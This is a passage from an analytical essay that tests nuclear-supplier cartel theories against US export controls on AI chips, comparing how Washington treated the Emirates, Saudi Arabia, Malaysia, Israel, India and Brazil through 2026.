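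The discount factor also reflects how long suppliers expect the agreement to last. If each thinks there is a 30% chance that the agreement will collapse before the next period for an unrelated reason, such as an election, the discount factor can be no higher than 0.7. At 0.7, two or three suppliers without a rivalry could still cooperate, but five suppliers or two rivals could not.

The example leaves out the danger that a client, once it has the bomb, will ignore the wishes of the supplier that helped it. If the supplier expects the resulting loss to equal half of *V*, and there is no gain from rivalry, it gets only *V*/2 by breaking the agreement. Each of two suppliers would already get that much every period by cooperating, so both would show restraint even if they cared nothing about the future. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned something close to this from France and China.

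The example also treats suppliers and great powers as the same. In the nuclear market they were often different, since France and Canada sold technology that the United States wanted to restrict. A great power that can punish its allies for selling may hold together a cartel that would otherwise break up. But the example also assumes that everyone notices a forbidden sale at once, and Pakistan's exports show that a supplier can hide one for years.

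The suppliers in the example have also already agreed on their terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that when governments care more about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach, because governments that expect to live with the terms for a long time will hold out for better ones. Two patient great powers might be able to maintain a cartel for decades but take years to agree on what each may sell.

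### Does the lesson carry over to AI?

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist, reviewed 43 scholarly works that use the nuclear record to draw lessons for AI governance. She accepts that the technologies are very different but still finds the comparison useful, partly because it gives researchers ways to think about strategy and warnings about what has failed. It is reasonable to judge the two theories here by the same standard. They can apply to AI even if it doesn't resemble a bomb, but only if the market for AI works somewhat like the market for nuclear technology.

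The market for advanced chips resembles the market for nuclear technology. Few companies can make the chips or the equipment to produce them, newcomers gain when suppliers compete, and a great power can press its allies to restrict their sales. The United States has pressed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, much as it pressed France and Canada over nuclear sales to South Korea.

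The most common objection is that AI is easier to copy than nuclear technology. A state that wants enriched uranium has to build or buy a plant, while anyone can download an open-weight model. A cartel can survive one careless reactor sale, but a single developer that releases a model's weights supplies every buyer at once. The other suppliers cannot punish that developer by taking away its share of future sales if it was giving the model away free.

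This is a serious objection to applying either theory to finished models. It is a much weaker objection to applying them to chips, because a newcomer still needs chips to run a copied model.

Critics also say that AI has no sharp threshold. A nuclear test is hard to miss, and the great powers could agree on what they were trying to prevent. AI models improve gradually, so two governments could keep disagreeing about whether a newcomer had reached the frontier.

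The nuclear threshold was less sharp than this suggests. India called its test peaceful, and hedging states deliberately stopped short of building a bomb. The suppliers' group responded by restricting inputs to a bomb, namely enrichment and reprocessing plants. Governments can restrict large amounts of computing power for the same reason. But while an enrichment plant from 1975 produces the same material today, the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls every year. An AI cartel would therefore have to keep changing its limits, and each change would reopen the hard bargaining that Fearon describes.

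The moving frontier can also help the great powers. A developer that reaches the frontier and then loses access to new chips will soon fall behind, whereas a state that built a bomb in 1974 still has one. A forbidden sale of chips therefore does less lasting damage than one involving nuclear weapons, and a great power that fails to exclude a newcomer can try again later.

Another difference is that restraint would probably cost AI chip suppliers a larger share of their sales than it cost nuclear exporters, which would make them more tempted to break an agreement. Nuclear exporters could stop selling enrichment plants and still earn money from reactors. But the same AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to help train a frontier model. A cartel can therefore limit how many chips a buyer gets or who uses them, but it cannot ban the dangerous product and keep selling the harmless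 one.

The hardest condition to reproduce in AI is the shared interest of the great powers. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union colluded, both had large arsenals, and a new nuclear state threatened the position of each. China is still trying to catch up in AI, and the United States is using controls to try to prevent that. *Working with the Adversary*, from the American research organisation CNA, examines three Cold War attempts to manage nuclear risk and finds that great powers are more likely to cooperate when they do not consider relative material gains relevant. Relative gains are much of what the American and Chinese governments are competing for in AI.

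That could change if both governments feared what a third developer might do with a frontier model. The nuclear powers supplied India generously until they saw the risk in its nuclear test. If Early is right that suppliers learned mainly from that shock, governments may likewise sell AI chips on easy terms until a newcomer does something that frightens them all. By then, some of the technology they want to restrict may already be available to download.

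## What explains who is excluded and who is admitted in AI

The AI supply chain offers a rough test of Gheorghe's theory that a single great power controls suppliers best. If she is right, American terms should be strictest in the parts of the chain that the United States dominates and loosest in those where China is a serious competitor. But between 2023 and 2026, the United States went from requiring licences for chips sent to the Emirates to letting G42 buy them without a licence, even though American dominance in chips barely changed. Something other than the number of great powers must explain the looser terms.

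### Suppliers at each layer

A simple count of companies would treat Huawei and Nvidia as equals. Economists often use the effective number of suppliers instead, which gives large suppliers more weight:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared market shares)

Two suppliers with half the market each give 1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. If one has 96% and the other 4%, the result is about 1.08, close to the monopoly value of 1.

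Gheorghe's theory is about great powers, so the table compares China with the United States and the allied companies that follow American export policy.

| Layer | American side | Chinese side | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, the only supplier | None | 1.0 |
| AI chips (expected 2026 output of Nvidia and Huawei, in H100-equivalents) | 23 million | 880,000 | 1.08 |
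| Cloud (share of world AI compute owned at the end of 2025) | 71% (five companies) | about 5% | 1.14 |
| Models (notable models of 2025) | 50 | 30 | 1.88 |

These figures are rough. The last row doesn't account for quality, and the American lead in the best models is larger than 50 to 30. For a buyer in a third country, the figure for chips is even closer to one, because Huawei has exported so few. Before the export controls, Nvidia had about 95% of the market for advanced AI chips even in China, according to *Nvidia's next big build is a bridge back to China* (Carroll, 2025).

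Gheorghe notes that buyers cannot play suppliers off against each other when there is only one seller, a situation that has hardly ever occurred in the nuclear market. A newcomer that wants advanced chips in 2026 comes close to facing a single seller. Gheorghe's theory therefore predicts very tight control over machines, chips and cloud services, and much looser control over models.

### How well the predictions fit

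The prediction for lithography machines is correct, as China has gone without ASML's most advanced machines since 2019. The prediction for models also fits, since BIS never enforced its control on model weights and the order against Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days. While that order was in force, any newcomer could still download a capable Chinese model.

The record on chips is mixed. The United States got demanding terms from G42 and Humain, which both turned away from Huawei. But it loosened its terms for China by allowing sales of the H20 and then the H200. A House committee disclosed in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick*. Huawei made too few chips to force Washington to do this. Gheorghe assumes that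 great powers want to restrict the market, but a dominant power that can restrict it may not want to.

The number of great powers explains policy on cloud services worst. American companies already dominated these services in 2022, yet the US government left Chinese companies largely free to rent advanced chips abroad for four more years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's doubts about its legal powers explain that delay better.

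The order of the layers also has a simpler explanation. Governments would find a lithography machine weighing well over a hundred tonnes easier to control than a model, which is a file, however many great powers there were. Better evidence for Gheorghe's theory comes from within the chip layer, where the physical product stays the same and only the competition varies. When Huawei bid for Egypt's data centres, the State Department began assembling a rival offer. When Malaysia leaned towards Huawei for its government cloud, Washington offered money and let Malaysia keep control of the project. Both cases fit the theory, but the projects were small.

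Neither the number of great powers nor their rivalry can explain the change in the Emirates' treatment. If the rivalry between the United States and China eased after 2023, Gheorghe's theory predicts tighter control over suppliers, but the controls affecting G42 loosened. If the rivalry intensified, the theory predicts looser control everywhere, but BIS tightened its rules for Malaysia four months after relaxing them for the Emirates. The theory is more useful for explaining the terms of admission. Washington could ask for a great deal in return because no rival could have supplied the Emirati campus.

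### Friendship and military reach

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig compared two theories of why great powers strongly oppose the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases and much less in others. According to political relationship theory, a state opposes nuclear weapons in the hands of its enemies but worries less about its friends having them. According to power-projection theory, a state opposes them wherever it could otherwise use military force, because a nuclear-armed country is much harder to invade or threaten. On this view, a great power loses little if nuclear weapons spread to a country beyond its military reach, and may even help that country get them.

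Kroenig tested both theories against the policies of the great powers from 1945 to 2000. He found some support for each, but the power projection theory performed significantly better. That theory implies that a state with worldwide military reach should oppose nuclear weapons even among its friends. But *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) describes how some American officials and experts wanted exceptions for selected friends after the French and Chinese nuclear tests. They thought that these countries would get the bomb anyway or that their weapons might make the United States safer.

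In AI, friendship with the United States explains who is excluded and who is admitted better than power-projection theory does. The United States has forces based in the Emirates and could use force there far more easily than against China. The theory therefore predicts that Washington would resist an Emirati developer more than a Chinese one, but Washington resisted the Chinese one more.

One likely reason is that a frontier model does not protect a country from attack the way a nuclear weapon does, so an Emirati model would barely limit what American forces could do. Military reach may even make admission easier, because a great power has more ways to punish a partner that depends on its protection. If AI came to decide wars, however, the United States would have Kroenig's motive to exclude even its friends.

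### Diversion, payment and alternatives

BIS usually cites the risk of diversion to explain how it treats third countries, and A&O Shearman says this is also why BIS named five countries in November 2026. There is evidence for some of this. Later that month, BIS added the cloud company Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

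A newcomer may also get better treatment because it has more to offer, such as investment, energy or military help, or because it could buy elsewhere. These explanations can conflict. A serious Chinese offer, for example, gives a country more bargaining power but may make Washington trust it less.

### Lobbying and disputes in Washington

American companies and officials disagree about whom to supply, so a newcomer's treatment can depend on whom the president listens to. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the United States restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in April 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, then met President Trump, and by July the company had been assured that it would get licences, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026)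 credits Huang with helping to win the reversal.

Huang had influence with the president. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that Huang resigned in November 2026 and that Trump helped persuade Nvidia's board to reappoint him eleven days later. Nvidia also had a strong reason to lobby. In the three months to July 26, 2026, its sales to companies headquartered in China were $7.9 billion, or about 8% of its revenue, according to Observer.

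But the administration had its own reasons to resume H20 sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a "negotiating chip", which fits Lutnick's account that the sales were part of an exchange for rare earths. Negotiations with China also led BIS to suspend its "Affiliates Rule" within two months of issuing it, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). The rule had extended some Entity List restrictions to affiliates of the listed companies.

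Nvidia's lobbying is a poor explanation for the choice between newcomers, because the company profits from sales to both Malaysia and the Emirates. Microsoft has a more specific interest in the Emirates, since it owns part of G42 and its president sits on G42's board. In Malaysia, American cloud companies had less reason to oppose the November rule, because it exempts them and burdens their local competitors.

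Disputes between departments can delay decisions. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 but did not blacklist the company until November 2026. Fakti.bg's *The Nvidia Scandal Shakes the Trump Administration* reports that Bessent said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had supported the listing for months, while Commerce "holds the pen". It also relays an Axios report that Trump had approved action at least three times against companies suspected of diversion. Commerce denies that Bessent was in direct conflict with Lutnick. It may also have waited because the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation.

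House Democrats are examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to lead, affected his decisions on chips. They have not established any wrongdoing, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath*.

WilmerHale sees a similar split behind the November rule, since the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. If Commerce had prevailed, Malaysian companies might still be importing chips without licences. Some officials may therefore have wanted the rule because of diversion, but its timing depended on the balance between departments.

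Domestic politics can also make American policy less effective. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that political polarisation, a less favourable balance of power and a loss of legitimacy have weakened American efforts against nuclear proliferation. In AI, a new president abandoned the Diffusion Rule within four months. A newcomer that gives up Chinese suppliers in return for American chips must consider whether the next administration will honour the bargain.

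### Six countries compared

Comparing similar countries can help to separate these causes. In January 2025 Washington's AI Diffusion Rule put the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Israel, India and Brazil in the same broad category. None was among the 18 partners that Kelley Drye lists, so each faced the default national quota. BIS never enforced those quotas, and by December 2026 Washington treated the six countries very differently.

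| Country | Relationship with the United States | Diversion concern | What it offers | Chinese chips as an alternative | Treatment in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | Defence partner, helped in the war against Iran | G42's past ties to China | $1.4 trillion pledge, energy | Given up by G42 | No licence for approved buyers |
| Saudi Arabia | Security partner | Covered by the 2023 rule against diversion | Investment, energy | Given up by Humain | Licence needed |
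| Malaysia | Trade partner | Suspected smuggling | Data-centre sites | Considered for the government cloud | Licence needed, except for American companies |
| Israel | Close military partner | Not named by BIS | Chip designers, military ties | Unclear | No licence for imports, but new limits on chip designers |
| India | Partner against China | Some traced shipments | Large market, engineers | Unclear | No licence |
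| Brazil | Trade partner | Named by BIS | Large market | Unclear | Licence needed, except for American companies |

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the best-matched pair. Both are rich Gulf monarchies with American forces on their territory. BIS restricted both in October 2023, and each country's main developer rejected Huawei and received permission for 35,000 chips in November 2025. Wealth, military reach and the lack of a Chinese alternative therefore cannot easily explain why only the Emirates moved up in July 2026.

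Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its role in the war against Iran among BIS's reasons for the upgrade. The defence status dates from 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026), so that status alone cannot explain the timing. The UAE's help during the war fits the timing better.

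This pair supports friendship as a cause, if friendship means recent help to Washington rather than a long-standing partnership. The evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know what Washington asked of Saudi Arabia during the war. The two countries also differ in the size of their investment pledges and the extent of their ties to American AI companies, so payment may still have played a part.

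Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) explains that the 2023 US rule required licences for chip exports to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless they also belonged to A:5 or A:6. The requirement covered the Emirates but not Malaysia. Three years later, the Emirati company G42 could buy chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company needed one.

The risk of diversion could explain some of this, because one large campus is easier to inspect than the data centres of many Malaysian operators. But BIS worried about leakage from both countries, and the Emirates had also promised far more investment. Malaysia was put on the list even though it was tightening its own supervision. Shortly before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

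The cases of Malaysia and G42 weaken the idea that a good alternative always leads to better treatment. Malaysia had a Chinese option for its government cloud, yet it got a stricter rule than G42, which had given up Huawei's equipment. The Chinese option may have helped Malaysia with that project, but not with the rest of its industry.

By contrast, any American company can receive chips in Malaysia without this licence, while in the Emirates only the eight on the approved list can, though others may apply to join it. The United States has therefore become more wary of Malaysian companies as owners of chips, but no more wary of Malaysia than of the Emirates as a place to put them.

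Israel and the Emirates show how much access depends on which input a newcomer needs. Israel belongs to Group A:6, so any ordinary Israeli company can import advanced chips without a licence. This is less restrictive than the Emirates' list of approved buyers, and it fits Israel's longer and closer military partnership with the United States. But the November rule restricted Israeli chip designers.

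Friendship explains the first fact but not the second. One possible explanation of the second is that the United States worries more about a country that could become an independent supplier, as Israel might, than about one that only buys. But BIS wrote the rule on designers in terms of country groups and gave no sign of aiming it at Israel, so its effect on Israel may be an accident of drafting. If BIS soon exempts Israeli designers, an accident will be the better explanation.

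**India and Brazil** are both large emerging economies that want their own AI developers, and both faced American tariffs of 50% on many of their goods in August 2025. In November 2026, India kept its access to chips while Brazil lost access. Public evidence of diversion does not fully explain the difference. C4ADS traced diverted shipments through India, Vietnam and Malaysia, but of those three, BIS put only Malaysia on its list. Officials may have had secret evidence about Brazil.

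Alignment against China is a more plausible explanation. India has a disputed border with China and signed both the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations. BIS gave India favourable status before the chip controls, placing it in Group A:5 in 2018. But that status did not guarantee India's exemption. Singapore was in Group A:6, which the 2023 rule also exempted, and BIS named it anyway.

Kroenig's preferred theory, power-projection theory, also appears to fit the six countries, but probably by coincidence. India and Israel, the two with nuclear weapons, are the only two whose ordinary companies can import chips without special permission. The theory would predict this, since the United States cannot easily use force against either. But Japan and Germany have the same access without nuclear weapons, while China has hundreds of them and faces much stricter controls.

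Six countries are too few to measure how much each cause matters, especially when friendship, investment and cooperation on export controls tend to occur together. Comparing pairs of countries is more useful for ruling out simple explanations, since neither wealth nor diversion risk nor a Chinese alternative can alone explain all four comparisons.

### If China became a large exporter of advanced chips

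If Huawei solved its memory shortage and exported half as much computing power to third countries as American companies did, it would have one-third of the supply there and they would have two-thirds. The effective number of suppliers would rise from about 1 to 1.8. China would need far more production to export that much. Supplying ten newcomers with 50,000 H100-equivalents each would take 57% of the total computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

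Under Gheorghe's theory, newcomers would then get looser terms. If Washington refused a Malaysian developer a licence, the developer could order a comparable cluster from Huawei, and American officials would know this when making their decision. They would also have less reason to refuse, because China would have plenty of good chips of its own and little use for smuggled American ones. Washington might therefore drop its licence requirement for Malaysia, and future partners might not have to promise as much as the Emirates did.

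However, a second supplier could split the market into two blocs. The United States already wants its partners to avoid Huawei's chips, and it would have more reason to insist on this once those chips were good. The difficulty of mixing chips from different suppliers would help it do so. India could buy one reactor from Canada and another from the United States because each was a separate project. An AI developer needs thousands of chips that work together, and its engineers have to adapt their software to each supplier's hardware. It might get a good offer for its first cluster and then find it expensive to switch suppliers.

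This objection is convincing for countries that rely on American protection, such as South Korea and the Gulf states. Washington could threaten much more than their chip supply, and it used this kind of pressure when South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant. The objection is less convincing for Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, which have no comparable security guarantee to lose. They would probably get better terms, at least for their first large purchase.

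The experiment would also distinguish Gheorghe's explanation from the simpler one, that physical goods are easy to stop at a border. Chips would be as easy to stop as before, so if American terms loosened only where Huawei was competing, her theory would explain most of the change.

### If the United States and China agreed to keep third states out

If Washington and Beijing agreed that no third state should train frontier models, they might require joint approval for any cluster above 514 million TPP. A cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. G42's 35,000 GB300s have about four times that capacity. The UAE would lose the frontier access it had bargained for, and France and South Korea would face a limit for the first time.

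How a country was treated would then depend less on friendship and more on whether it could reach the frontier. Most governments have no plans to do so and might comply willingly in return for access to American and Chinese models. Only a few would need to be coerced, and Coe and Vaynman expect collusion to work in that situation. The number of great powers also favours collusion. Russia supplies almost none of the means of frontier AI, whereas the Quincy Institute worries about a nuclear arms race between all three of the United States, China and Russia.

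The two governments would find it hard to reach the agreement. China would have little reason to help protect an American lead, so it would probably ask for advanced chips in return. The United States would then have to stop excluding Chinese developers to exclude everyone else. China would also have to stop its companies from releasing their best open models, since a newcomer could otherwise start from one of them.

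Even if the United States and China accepted those drawbacks, they both depend on equipment made by some of the countries they would want to exclude. In 1976 the United States persuaded France and Canada to withhold nuclear technology from South Korea, which did not supply any of that technology itself. An AI agreement would need South Korea to keep selling memory chips to American and Chinese developers while accepting a ban on its own developers. Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands would be in the same position. The United States could put pressure on all four, but a dispute that stopped their deliveries would also stop frontier training in both great powers.

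They would probably demand exemptions or a share in the permitted projects. Either great power might also treat a friendly foreign developer as its own. Washington could do this without openly breaking the agreement, through a rule like the one that gives G42 until April 2027 to become a US company. Beijing would then have to decide whether an American-owned laboratory in Abu Dhabi still counted as a third state's.

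The agreement could therefore be effective against countries such as India and Brazil, which hold no chokepoint in the chip supply chain and have no great power likely to adopt their developers. It would be much weaker against South Korea or Japan. The great powers would end up admitting the countries that could harm them most, even if others were closer allies or safer customers.
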